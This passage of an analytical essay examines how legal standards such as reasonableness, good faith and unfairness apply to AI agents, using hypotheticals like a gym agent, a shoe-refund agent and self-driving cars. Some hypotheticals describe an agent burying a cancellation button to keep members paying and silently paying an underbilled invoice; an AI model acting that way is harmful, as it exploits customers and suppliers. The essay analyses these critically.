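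| What the conduct violates | Example | Estimated probability that a participant says the rule was broken |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Text only | Brand-new shoes | 62% |
| Purpose only | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

Text mattered more than purpose, as Hart's view would suggest, and the legally trained participants showed the same pattern. But purpose mattered too, since participants judged new shoes much more leniently than dirty boots. The park rule was the one exception to the pattern. The experimenters used a toy car as the case that violated only the text, but participants mostly did not consider it a vehicle.

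The preference for text did not hold consistently in two further studies. In the third study, separate groups judged whether someone in 24 borderline cases had broken a rule, violated its text or deserved moral blame. Average verdicts on rule-breaking correlated about as strongly with blame (0.61) as with text (0.55). The fourth study returned to clear conflicts between text and purpose, and 364 people rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the rule had been broken. When the experimenters did not ask about blame, violations of text alone averaged 3.46 and violations of purpose alone 3.54, practically no difference. When they did ask about blame, the averages were 4.58 for text and 3.45 for purpose. People apparently read the rule more literally when they could record their moral verdict separately. Among the legally trained participants alone, this shift was too small to rule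 out chance.

Struchiner and colleagues could not tell whether purpose is part of what people mean by a rule or whether blame merely distorts their answers. In *Rule is a dual character concept*, Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen (2023) favor a version of the first explanation. They compare "rule" to "father", which has a descriptive sense and a normative one, so someone can say that a neglectful man is a father and also that he is no real father. Two such senses of "rule" would explain why about half of participants say that a blameless violation of the text breaks the rule and half say that it doesn't.

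A larger project covered 15 countries and had 5,794 participants across all its studies. Hannikainen (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, reports that people mostly followed the letter of a rule, and that legal experts did so more than laypeople. The strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one scenario, in which a law punished any driver with a trace of alcohol on the breath. A driver who had used mouthwash would violate only the law's text, while one who had taken ecstasy would violate only its purpose. In a separate two-player game, participants interpreted rules more literally when they had an incentive to match each other's answers without communicating.

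None of this settles what a court should do, and the 2020 experiments made the task easier for participants by stating each rule's purpose. But the coordination game suggests that an agent has good reason to give weight to a rule's text, because people who disagree about the rule's purpose can still all read the text. That reason is much weaker for the delivery robot, because people can't coordinate on a literal meaning if they disagree about what it is.

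### Whether the law runs out

Hart thought that when a case falls in the penumbra and nothing else in the legal system settles it, the judge has discretion and must make new law. If he was right, an operator who sends the robot across the park breaks no settled law, but a court may later decide that the robot was a vehicle and apply that decision to the operator. The operator can try to predict the decision, but there is no existing answer to look up.

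The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this view in "The Model of Rules" (1967) by distinguishing weak and strong senses of discretion. If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because applying the order takes judgment. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men he likes, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because the order sets no standard for the choice. Dworkin also called discretion weak when an official has the final say. He accepted that judges have to use judgment in hard cases, but denied that this frees them from legal standards.

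Dworkin's main example was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The will was valid, and the statutes on wills made no exception for murderers. The New York court refused him the property, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin held that this principle was already part of the law, so the murderer never had a right to the estate. Hart replied, in a postscript published in 1994 after his death, that legal principles do bind judges but, like rules, can fail to settle a case.

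Dworkin came to argue that almost every hard case has a right answer, which follows from the interpretation that best fits past legal decisions and shows them in the best moral light. On his view, the robot's operator either already has a duty to stay out of the park or doesn't, and can be mistaken about which. An operator who wants to obey the law has to reason much as a judge would, including about morality. If Dworkin is right, the objection from open-ended law applies to any rule with a doubtful case, not just to rules that use words like "reasonable".

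In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), Timothy Endicott gave a strong argument against the view that every legal case has a right answer. A 1994 English statute gives police powers against night-time raves whose music is likely to cause serious distress to local residents. Endicott imagined a million rave organisers, each playing imperceptibly quieter music than the one before, from deafening down to inaudible. If every case has a right answer, one organiser must be the last whose music meets the statutory test, which is very hard to believe when nobody could hear the difference between that rave and the next. Dworkin's method does not obviously help, because "best fits" and "best moral light" are vague too.

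A court must decide every case that reaches it, and vague laws still guide people in clear cases. But in Endicott's view, no sharp line separates clear cases from unclear ones, so an agent can't simply sort its options into those the law settles and those it doesn't.

The philosopher John Horty thinks that past decisions, rather than a core of meaning, determine how much remains open. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain his account using Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because its motor makes it fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then treat an equally dangerous motorized scooter as a vehicle. It must not treat a child's tricycle as one, because recreation is the only reason that applies. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has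 weighed, so the next court may decide either way.

The delivery robot is slow, unlike the moped, but it is used commercially rather than for recreation. Commercial use is a new consideration, so the moped decision probably wouldn't settle the robot's case. If everyone agreed on the reason for that decision, the robot's operator would at least know which question was still open.

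## What a standard leaves to judgment, and whose judgment it is

Applying a standard takes judgment, but not always moral judgment. A jury that has to decide whether a driver went too fast may spend most of its time on how wet the road was. An AI agent could describe the road without any view about right and wrong. It also matters whether the driver, the police officer or the jury is supposed to make these judgments.

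### Five kinds of judgment

A finding of fact concerns what happened or what the conditions were, such as whether there was ice on a shop's steps at 9 a.m. Two people who disagree about how much shopkeepers owe their customers should still agree about the ice. When the evidence is poor, deciding how to act on it involves values. If a blurred camera image suggests a 20% chance of ice, someone has to decide whether that is enough to send a worker out with salt, which means weighing the risk of a bad fall against that of a wasted trip.

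A judgment of degree concerns how much is enough or too much. Hunt (2016), in *What the Epistemic Account of Vagueness Means for Legal Interpretation*, imagines a jogger, Jane, who hears a child struggling in a large, shallow lake. She wades in some yards and turns back, and the child drowns. A Vermont statute requires people to give "reasonable assistance" to someone in grave danger if they can do so safely. Jane's defence works like Endicott's row of rave organisers. She argues that if the law can require her to take one step, it can require her to take 500, which is absurd.

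It doesn't seem absurd for Jane to walk 500 steps through shallow water to save a drowning child, but it would be absurd if she were rescuing a hat. Anyone can measure how far she walked, but deciding how far she should have walked means weighing her trouble against the child's life. Other judgments of degree, such as whether it is dark enough to count as night, involve hardly any evaluation.

A finding about custom concerns what a group usually does. If a contract requires a plumber to work to the usual standard of the trade, a court can hear from other plumbers, and a judge who thinks the whole trade careless can still describe its practice accurately. But it is often unclear whether a law refers to custom at all. In *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, the legal philosopher Gardner imagines a juror who must decide whether a reasonable person would have believed what the defendant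 believed. If "reasonable" means average, she should report what her neighbours would have believed, including their prejudices. If it means justified, she has to judge the belief herself.

Customs also arise for reasons that have little to do with considered judgment. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025) describes American drivers who routinely go 10 miles per hour over the limit because they know police rarely ticket anyone below that. Because this custom follows the enforcement threshold, it is little evidence of what speed is safe.

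Someone applying a standard might instead predict what an official would decide. An accountant can predict that the tax office will reject an expense as unreasonable while thinking the tax office wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a law-following agent might judge whether an action is legal by predicting what some court would do. In familiar cases, prediction probably does allow someone to apply a standard without evaluating anything. In unfamiliar cases, the predictor has to work through the reasons as a judge would, though perhaps without endorsing them. Not everyone can rely on prediction, because a jury, for example, cannot find out what is reasonable by predicting its own verdict.

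Weighing one good against another requires a value judgment. Suppose a bakery runs loud fans at four in the morning beside a block of flats, and a court has to decide whether the noise is unreasonable. Even a judge who knew the exact volume, the habits of other bakeries and the likely result of an appeal would still have to decide how much the neighbours' sleep matters compared with the baker's trade.

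Gardner thinks that "reasonable" basically means "justified", and that an action is justified when no other reasons outweigh or exclude the reasons the person acted on. If he is right, the other four kinds of judgment mostly provide considerations to weigh, except where the law has narrowed the question to one of them. Gardner adds that more than one option may be justified. An English court applying the *Wednesbury* test overturns a public authority's decision only if no reasonable authority could have made it, even if the court itself would have decided differently.

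### Power for officials or a task for the person governed

Many lawyers think a standard gives power to officials. According to *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, the US Supreme Court shares the Montana majority's worry that vague criminal statutes delegate lawmaking to police, prosecutors, judges and juries, a list that does not include the person who has to obey the statute.

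Justice Holmes described that person's position in *Nash v. United States* (1913), a criminal antitrust case in the U.S. Supreme Court. He observed that a man's fate often depends on his estimating "some matter of degree" as the jury will later estimate it. Holmes saw no constitutional difficulty in this, but 85 years later, in Stanko's case, the Montana justices found one under their state's constitution. Private contracts can shift power similarly. Scott and Triantis explain in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* that when parties promise "best efforts", they leave the choice of proxies (the observable facts that will stand in for effort) to the litigation stage.

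Gardner argues that the reasonable person allows the law to "pass the buck" to whoever decides the facts, usually a juror or magistrate. Lawyers call reasonableness a question of fact, even when deciding it takes moral judgment, because they leave it to that person and one jury's reasons do not become law for the next. The verdict therefore depends on the standards of the people who reach it. Gardner cites research by Mayo Moran, who found that courts often excused boys for yielding to the temptation of a dangerous game but seldom considered the same excuse for girls. A girl could therefore have thought hard about what was reasonable and still lost her case.

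The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks this account leaves out the first person to apply the standard. In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011), he discusses a "reasonable speed" statute from a 1917 Ohio case. He argues that such a law guides drivers by requiring them to work out what speed suits the circumstances, and that this respects their capacity for agency as much as a rule does. In a lecture published by the British Academy (2011), he recalls learning to drive in New Zealand, where signs marked "Limited Speed Zones" with no special numerical limit. On his reading, the sign meant "Now is the time to check the weather and the road conditions". A driver thinking about lunch would start thinking about the road, and might not have done so without the sign.

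The economist Friedrich Hayek blamed words like "fair" and "reasonable" for growing arbitrariness in the law. Waldron replies that evaluative words can also narrow what people have to think about. For example, a ban on "degrading" punishment requires officials to judge whether a punishment is degrading, not whether it is good overall.

Gardner and Waldron disagree about how much the word "reasonable" adds to a law. For Gardner, a law that requires only reasonable conduct leaves people where they were, since they already had reason to act reasonably. Waldron denies that such terms are empty slogans like "Do the right thing", according to a Jotwell review of his 2023 book. Both seem partly right about the speed sign. The sign gives drivers no new reason to slow down on ice, but it affects when they think about ice.

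### A driver in fog

Iowa's 1954 code, quoted in *State v. Coppes*, required a "careful and prudent" speed that took account of traffic, the surface and width of the highway, and "any other conditions then existing". Suppose a driver under that law meets fog at six in the morning. The section does not list fog, so she has to recognise it as one of the other conditions. She estimates how far she can see, remembers that the road bends, considers that a cyclist might be round the bend and that she might be late for her shift, and slows to 35.

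The driver makes that decision alone. She will make hundreds like it, and no official will review any of them unless she crashes or an officer stops her. The view that she only bears a risk overlooks nearly all the occasions on which people apply the statute. But if she does hit the cyclist, a jury may decide that 25 was the fastest reasonable speed, and its decision will override hers, however carefully she made it. Waldron's account explains her initial decision well, but it gives her no protection if the jury disagrees.

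Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, accepts that standards work best where there is good reason to expect people and officials to apply them alike, and worst where there is good reason not to. Driving in fog is a favorable case, because most jurors drive and want to avoid the same kind of crash. More broadly, Tobia et al. (2025) surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Poland and the United States, and found a shared core in how people judge what is reasonable. Still, two people can share a concept of reasonableness and disagree about whether driving at 35 in fog was too fast. Waldron (2015), in *How to Do Things with Standards*, notes that in a divided society people may be unable to tell whose values officials will apply to them.

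### Ten thousand decisions before a trial

English law requires shops to sell goods of satisfactory quality, meaning the quality a reasonable person would consider satisfactory. Suppose an online shoe shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent decides 200 refund claims a week, based on photographs of split soles and the price and age of the shoes.

A customer who sued would have to wait for a trial. London Review of Books' *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law* cites a Ministry of Justice figure from December 2023, when claims for less than £10,000 took over a year on average to come to trial. By then the agent would have made more than 10,000 decisions. If it had wrongly refused one customer in twenty, more than 500 people would have gone without refunds they were owed, and few would have sued over a pair of shoes.

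The court still makes the final decision, but it decides late and in very few cases. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators can no longer manage risk by supervising after the event when firms use autonomous AI. Customers bear most of the cost of the agent's errors, even though the law governs the shop, so the claim that the governed party bears the risk also needs correcting.

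Waldron's account also fits awkwardly, because the standard was supposed to make the shop think, and the shop has handed the thinking to software. The agent may do it well. It examines every photograph, probably more attentively than a tired clerk would, so reminding it to pay attention adds little. It still needs a way to decide how long a £40 shoe ought to last. Gardner's view makes this harder, because a person told to act as she should have acted anyway can draw on a lifetime of ordinary moral reasons, while an agent built only to serve the shop has just the shop's interests and what it learned in training about what other people consider reasonable.

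### Proportionality in war

Proportionality in the law of war is probably the hardest standard. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a commander wants to bomb a radio relay on top of a block of flats, and her staff expect the attack to kill six civilians. They can investigate who lives there and estimate how long the enemy would take to restore communications. Even with those facts, she must still judge whether interrupting enemy communications for that long is worth six civilian lives.

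More precise measurement would not fully solve the problem. Suppose she cannot say whether six deaths would be excessive, and her staff then find a smaller bomb that would kill five. The new plan is clearly better, yet she may be just as unsure whether it is lawful. If the relay were worth exactly six lives, saving one of them should settle the matter. She might not know the correct exchange rate, but it seems more likely that there isn't one. Extreme cases remain clear, since nobody could justify killing a hundred people to destroy one empty truck.

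People with different training also weigh these things differently. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give military advantage and civilian injury the same relative values. It suggested leaving the decision to a "reasonable military commander". This identifies who should decide but not how to weigh the two, and choosing a commander over a lawyer may itself affect the result.

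The treaty concerns the harm and advantage an attacker expects before the attack, so the commander has to make the first judgment. Courts review very few attacks, so hers is usually the last judgment as well. Waldron's description of who does the thinking fits her better than it fits the driver. But his condition for standards to work well is far from met, because there is good reason to expect that others would judge differently. An agent that approved or rejected attacks would also have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage without a common measure. An observer who compared enough of its decisions could work out roughly how many civilian deaths it would accept in an attack on a relay.

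### When every copy judges alike

Waldron describes a rule as a value judgment that lawmakers have made "upstream", and a standard as one they have partly left to people downstream, on the streets or in the courtroom. When copies of one model apply a standard, much of the judgment moves back upstream, to the developer rather than the legislature. By Kaplow's test of timing, this makes the standard more like a rule, because training has largely settled how the copies will decide before any of them acts. But no published text states how they will decide, as it would with a rule, and the developer may not know either.

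Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that automating legal decisions merely shifts responsibility from lawyers, regulators and judges to the people who write the code. He was writing about hand-written programs. A developer who trains a model has less control over each answer, but responsibility seems to shift in much the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that law-following AI requires society to be comfortable with automatically carrying out choices about interpretation and values on a large scale.

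In fog, some human drivers go too fast and others too slowly, and a driver who misjudges the road may still meet one who hasn't. If every car runs the same model and the model picks 45 when the fastest safe speed is 35, every car is going too fast. Copies of a model do not always give identical answers, but they share their training, so they will tend to make errors in the same direction. Uniformity also matters when several answers are acceptable. Commanders who differ within the range of reasonable decisions will resolve some close cases in favor of the civilians. A model slightly biased against the civilians could resolve nearly all of those cases against them without making any decision that a court would call unreasonable.

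Custom also becomes weaker evidence. Cardozo trusted rules that courts drew from what careful people already do. But if one model handles most shoe complaints, a court that asks how shops usually treat split soles will mainly learn how that model treats them.

Uniform judgment has advantages. A tester could give an agent the same case of a child playing a dangerous game twice, changing only whether the child is a boy or a girl, and find the bias that Moran had to piece together from scattered court judgments. A developer can also correct every copy of an agent after one adverse verdict, which no state could do with its drivers. But the developer first has to decide what the verdict means for other cases. If a jury finds that one pair of shoes should have lasted longer, that is a finding of fact about those shoes, so a developer who retrains the agent has to supply the general rule.

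## What reasonableness, good faith and unfairness each require

Suppose an AI agent runs the back office of a gym. It decides whether to pay for salting the front steps, settles suppliers' invoices and designs the web page where members cancel. The law requires the gym to take reasonable care over the steps, to settle the invoices in good faith and not to treat its members unfairly. These standards call for different kinds of judgment. At least in the United States, the unfairness standard calls for less moral judgment than its name suggests.

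### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the man in charge of her had gone ashore the evening before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether her owner should have kept someone aboard. He wrote that the answer depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who takes no precautions is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

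Suppose salting the gym's steps all winter costs $400. Without salt, there is a 1% chance that a member will fall and suffer a $50,000 loss, so the expected loss is $500. If salt removes the whole risk, the gym should pay for it, because $400 prevents $500 of expected harm. If salt only halves the risk, it prevents just $250, so under the formula, the gym doesn't have to salt.

The probability is a prediction that accident records can support, but the $50,000 is partly a value judgment. Say it consists of $20,000 in hospital bills, $10,000 in lost wages and $20,000 for pain and months of struggling with stairs. The last $20,000 has no market price, and if the agent leaves it out, the expected loss drops to $300 and the steps can stay icy. Counting wages creates a different problem, because a retired member has none to lose. Her fall would cost $40,000, and the expected loss would be exactly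 $400. Under the formula, a gym with only retired members would not have to salt its steps, and an agent that applied the formula literally would accept that result unless somebody had told it to value everyone's safety equally.

Hand's own case also involved a burden that was hard to quantify. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since a man who lives aboard has to go ashore at times. He put no figure on that freedom or on anything else in the case. He held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the man had an excuse for being away.

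American law has not fully adopted the formula. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, lists the same three factors but does not tell courts to multiply them. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges rarely if ever mention the formula to juries. It also describes a rival theory, on which reasonable care means terms that free and equal people could all accept. On that theory, the gym's saving does not simply cancel out a member's broken hip.

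### Custom and the ideal

An agent cannot avoid putting a monetary value on injuries just by doing what other gyms do, because Hand ruled out relying on custom alone fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and each lost a barge in the gale that followed. Four other tows had taken shelter after receiving a radio forecast. The two tugs had only their masters' private radios, which were not working, and only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. The case did not require him to go quite that far, because he also found that the trade had no settled custom about radios.

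Ordinary people seem to care more about custom than Hand did, and less about his formula. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) gave 99 Americans descriptions of accidents and asked whether the defendant was negligent. He told some that 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken the missing precaution, and others that 10% would. He separately varied whether the precaution was worth its cost. Only custom affected the verdicts. His instructions did mention "ordinary care", which may have steered people towards custom, but real jury instructions use similar words. When he first tried the materials on a small class of law and economics students at Vanderbilt, almost all of them applied the cost test, so people can apply Hand's formula if they have been taught it.

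The ordinary concept of reasonableness also includes more than custom. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) divided 217 people into four groups, which estimated either the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable amount for 13 quantities that might matter in a legal dispute. People put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal delay at 7 and the legally reasonable delay at 10. The legally reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities.

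Tobia concludes that reasonableness depends partly on what people do and partly on what they should do. His results show this only for group averages, and he picked quantities for which he expected the average and the ideal to differ. The later ten-country survey found the same pattern for at least 85% of its questions in every country but India, where it appeared no more often than chance would predict. (These figures count ties, where the reasonable amount equalled the average or the ideal.) The amounts differed a lot between countries. Germans thought a landlord should give 48 hours' notice before entering a flat, and Americans 24. Even an agent that understood the concept perfectly therefore couldn't assume that a number from one country applied in another.

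Because the hybrid account gives custom some weight, the standard of care can fall when common practice gets worse. If most gyms stopped salting their steps, people's estimates of average care would fall, and their idea of reasonable care would probably fall too. Hand's remark about a lagging trade is a reason for courts to limit how far they follow that change.

Predicting a jury's verdict has another drawback, because jurors know how things turned out. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a therapist's assessment of how dangerous a patient was. Although the therapist had done the same thing in both versions, 24% called the therapist negligent when told that the patient had later become violent, compared with 6% when told that he had not. An agent that predicted verdicts accurately would include this bias in its idea of reasonable care and take too many precautions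 against memorable accidents. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, asks instead what concept would remain without such biases. That seems a better target for an agent, although deciding which influences are biases is partly a value judgment.

### Good faith

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and other commercial dealings that American states have enacted, defines good faith as honesty in fact and observance of "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Honesty in fact depends on what someone believed and intended, while fair dealing depends on how people in that line of business should treat each other. The Code originally required honesty of everyone but fair dealing only of merchants, according to *Official Comments to Article 1*, part of CALI's collection of American legal teaching materials.

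CALI's *Good Faith* uses the case of Reid, a customer whose bank would not extend him credit, to show why the difference between dishonesty and unfair dealing matters in court. To prove dishonesty, Reid would probably need documents that revealed what the bank's officers were thinking. To prove unfair dealing, he could call a banker to testify that a reasonable banker would have given him the credit. A 2001 revision of the Code put both honesty and fair dealing into the general definition of good faith.

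Fair dealing also differs from reasonable care. CALI's *Official Comments to Article 3* explain that it concerns the fairness of conduct, not how carefully somebody performs a task. A clerk who carelessly loses a cheque hasn't dealt unfairly with anyone.

Even honesty may involve some evaluation. Eisenberg (2018) argues in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* that a belief must be rational and have some basis in morality, as well as being sincere. A trader who sincerely thought it proper to cheat tourists would fail his test.

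Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 towels to the gym but mistakenly bills the gym for 100. The agent notices and pays the bill without comment. Whether the agent was honest in fact depends on details, such as whether it confirmed that the invoice was correct. The answer under fair dealing is clearer, since few traders would defend keeping 900 towels they knew they had not paid for. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, the duty of good faith applies to the performance and enforcement of every contract under the Code. Paying an invoice is performance, so the agent should tell the supplier about the mistake.

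The answer is less clear before the parties have a contract. If the agent finds towels listed at 40 cents instead of $4 and orders ten thousand, it isn't performing or enforcing a contract, so the Code's duty doesn't cover the order. American courts can still release a seller from a serious pricing mistake if the buyer had reason to know of it. But buyers have no general duty to protect sellers from bad bargains. A dealer who spots a valuable first edition in a box of $2 books can usually buy it without saying anything. An agent that searches thousands of listings for low prices will find both kinds, and has to distinguish accidental prices from those that reflect a seller's poor judgment.

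Good faith requires more under German law. Section 242 of the Civil Code requires people to perform their obligations as good faith demands, taking customary practice into account. Other sections require the parties to consider each other's interests from the start of negotiations. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that a public authority breaches that duty if it holds a bidder to a price based on a serious calculation error. An agent buying under German law would therefore have more reason to point out the 40-cent price before ordering.

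The same court had dealt with a software error in 2005. An employee of an online shop had entered a price of €2,650 for a laptop, but a program listed it on the website at €245, and a customer bought one. The court let the shop cancel the sale under the rules about mistake, not good faith, so the shop did not have to prove that the customer had noticed the error. A seller who cancels on this basis must normally compensate the buyer for what they lost by relying on the sale, unless the buyer knew or should have known of the mistake.

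Both systems leave the judge to decide how much one trader owes another. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, quoted by Feinman in the *Arkansas Law Review*, says that bad faith violates "community standards of decency, fairness or reasonableness". An agent could learn much about these standards by studying how traders behave, but it would still need to judge which common practices fall short of them, as Hand did with the tugs.

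Honesty in fact is hard to apply to an AI agent because it depends on a state of mind. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar difficulty in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a cryptocurrency exchange's software failed, a trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, found that he had not known of any mistake by the other side, and held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error.

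The majority's approach works poorly for an agent built on a language model, because no programmer wrote its pricing rule. The agent may write out its reasoning, and a note that "this price looks like an error" would be useful evidence. But Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its own reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth. They also cite a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which holds the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew or ought to have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. Like Lord Mance's rule, this lets a court decide without knowing how the machine reached its decision.

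### Unfairness

Section 5(n) of the Federal Trade Commission Act allows the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and the injury must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition.

The FTC once used a broader test. In 1964 it asked whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injured consumers. The Supreme Court mentioned those criteria with apparent approval in 1972. The FTC then relied on its unfairness power for ambitious proposals, including limits on television advertising to children, and Congress objected strongly. In December 1980 the FTC responded with a policy statement that made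 consumer injury the main question and stopped treating immorality as a separate ground. In 1994 Congress wrote the three-part test into the Act and provided that the FTC may treat public policy as evidence of unfairness but not as the primary basis for a finding.

Suppose the gym's agent tries out different cancellation pages and finds that moving the button four screens deep keeps 10,000 people a month paying $12 each for memberships they no longer want. The agent has made no false statement. Together the members lose $120,000 a month, and under the 1980 statement a small harm to many people can be substantial. Whether they could reasonably have avoided the loss depends on how hard a busy person should have to look for a button. The gym might argue that the extra screens prevent accidental cancellations. If those would have cost members $5,000 a month in rejoining fees, the benefit is far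 too small to outweigh the harm. The $120,000 the gym gains does not count, since it benefits neither consumers nor competition.

Most of that calculation is factual, and it resembles Hand's formula. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the FTC sued a hotel company after hackers broke into its systems three times and stole payment card data. The company argued that the law had not given it fair notice of how much security it needed. A federal appeals court disagreed. It said the three-part test called for a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger security, and that the company should have known its security might fail that analysis.

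Applying the unfairness test requires value judgments when the injury has no price. The FTC's 1980 policy statement said that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. But in 2024 a federal court in Idaho allowed the FTC to pursue a claim that the data broker Kochava had caused substantial injury by selling location data that could reveal visits to places such as clinics and churches. An AI agent that counted only lost money would have classified the sale as harmless.

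The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices uses a different test. A practice is unfair if it is contrary to "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive defines professional diligence as the skill and care that a trader may reasonably be expected to show, in line with honest market practice or good faith. The test for unfairness therefore includes both reasonableness and good faith. The directive also has more specific provisions on misleading and aggressive practices, and a list of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely stating that an offer is about to end.

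The hidden cancellation button would probably fail the European test too, but for different reasons. A regulator would ask whether an honest gym would design such a page and whether the page was likely to keep average members paying when they would otherwise have left. It would not have to show that members lost more than they gained. The directive's preamble describes the average consumer as someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, not as a statistical average, and tells courts to use their own judgment about how that person would typically react. If a practice targets a particular group, such as children, the test uses an average member of that group.

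### Whose reasonableness applies to a machine

Britain has gone further than most countries in choosing a human standard for machines. Its Automated Vehicles Act, dated 20 May 2024 in CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, requires ministers to write safety principles for self-driving cars. The principles must aim for safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain that are safer than they would be without such cars. British law already applies the careful and competent standard to human drivers, as the government notes in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

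A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose 95% of driving is attentive and leads to 2 crashes per million miles, while the other 5% leads to 22. The overall average is then 3. A self-driving car with 2.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than an attentive one.

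The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, had proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. People they consulted agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. In June 2026 the government chose the first option, safety equal to that of careful and competent drivers, in draft principles published in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act would have allowed a higher standard, and some respondents thought this one unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The government answered that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that demanding one could delay cars that would save lives.

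The draft has ten principles and no numerical target. The Department for Transport gives several reasons for not setting one: too few self-driving cars are on British roads to produce reliable statistics, accident rates vary with the type of road, and crash figures arrive only after ministers have had to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. American figures can't replace the missing British ones. Waymo's research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but its comparison was broadly with average drivers.

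The principles instead describe how a vehicle should behave. It should, for example, detect hazards, drive predictably and "adapt driving to road and weather conditions", which is close to what Montana's old speed law required of Rudy Stanko. They make the standard easier to test, but applying it still takes judgment. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more definite benchmark for automated lane-keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

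The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The government planned to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expected the full system to be ready by late 2027.

The British standard mainly governs whether a type of vehicle may go on the road. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a broader proposal in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, so companies could use AI to escape liability under laws that depend on intention. They would have courts apply objective standards instead, either by presuming that an AI system intended the foreseeable results of its actions or by asking whether it met a standard such as reasonable care. The people who design,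 deploy and use the system would be responsible.

In the towel case, their approach would rely mostly on fair dealing and very little on honesty in fact. That seems workable, but a purely objective standard would not excuse an agent for some honest mistakes that the law excuses in people.

Making a company responsible also changes the result of Hand's formula, since a manufacturer may have to take a precaution that no human driver could reasonably take. Suppose a software fix costs $2 million and prevents one $50,000 accident a year for every 2,000 cars. The expected benefit to the owner of one car is $25 a year, so it would be unreasonable for that owner to pay for the fix alone. A manufacturer with 100,000 cars would prevent $2.5 million of harm in the first year, so under Hand's formula it would have to make the fix.

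Other proposals would let the standard rise as machines improve. Ryan Abbott argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that once computers are safer than people at a task, courts should eventually judge people by what a computer would have done. Another proposal would compare an AI system's accident rate with the combined rate for humans and AI systems. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and self-driving cars have 1. The combined rate is 3.7 when the cars do 10% of the driving and 1.3 when they do 90%. A new system with 2 crashes per million miles would meet the standard at first but fail it later, without anyone amending the law.

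But the combined rate is an average, so it has the weakness Hand found in custom. If every manufacturer leaves out a cheap sensor, the rate includes the crashes the sensor would have prevented, and no manufacturer looks careless. A system that protects its passengers but hits more cyclists can also have a good overall rate. To prevent this, the British draft would have vehicles avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A rate also can't show whether a car was driving carelessly when it hit somebody.

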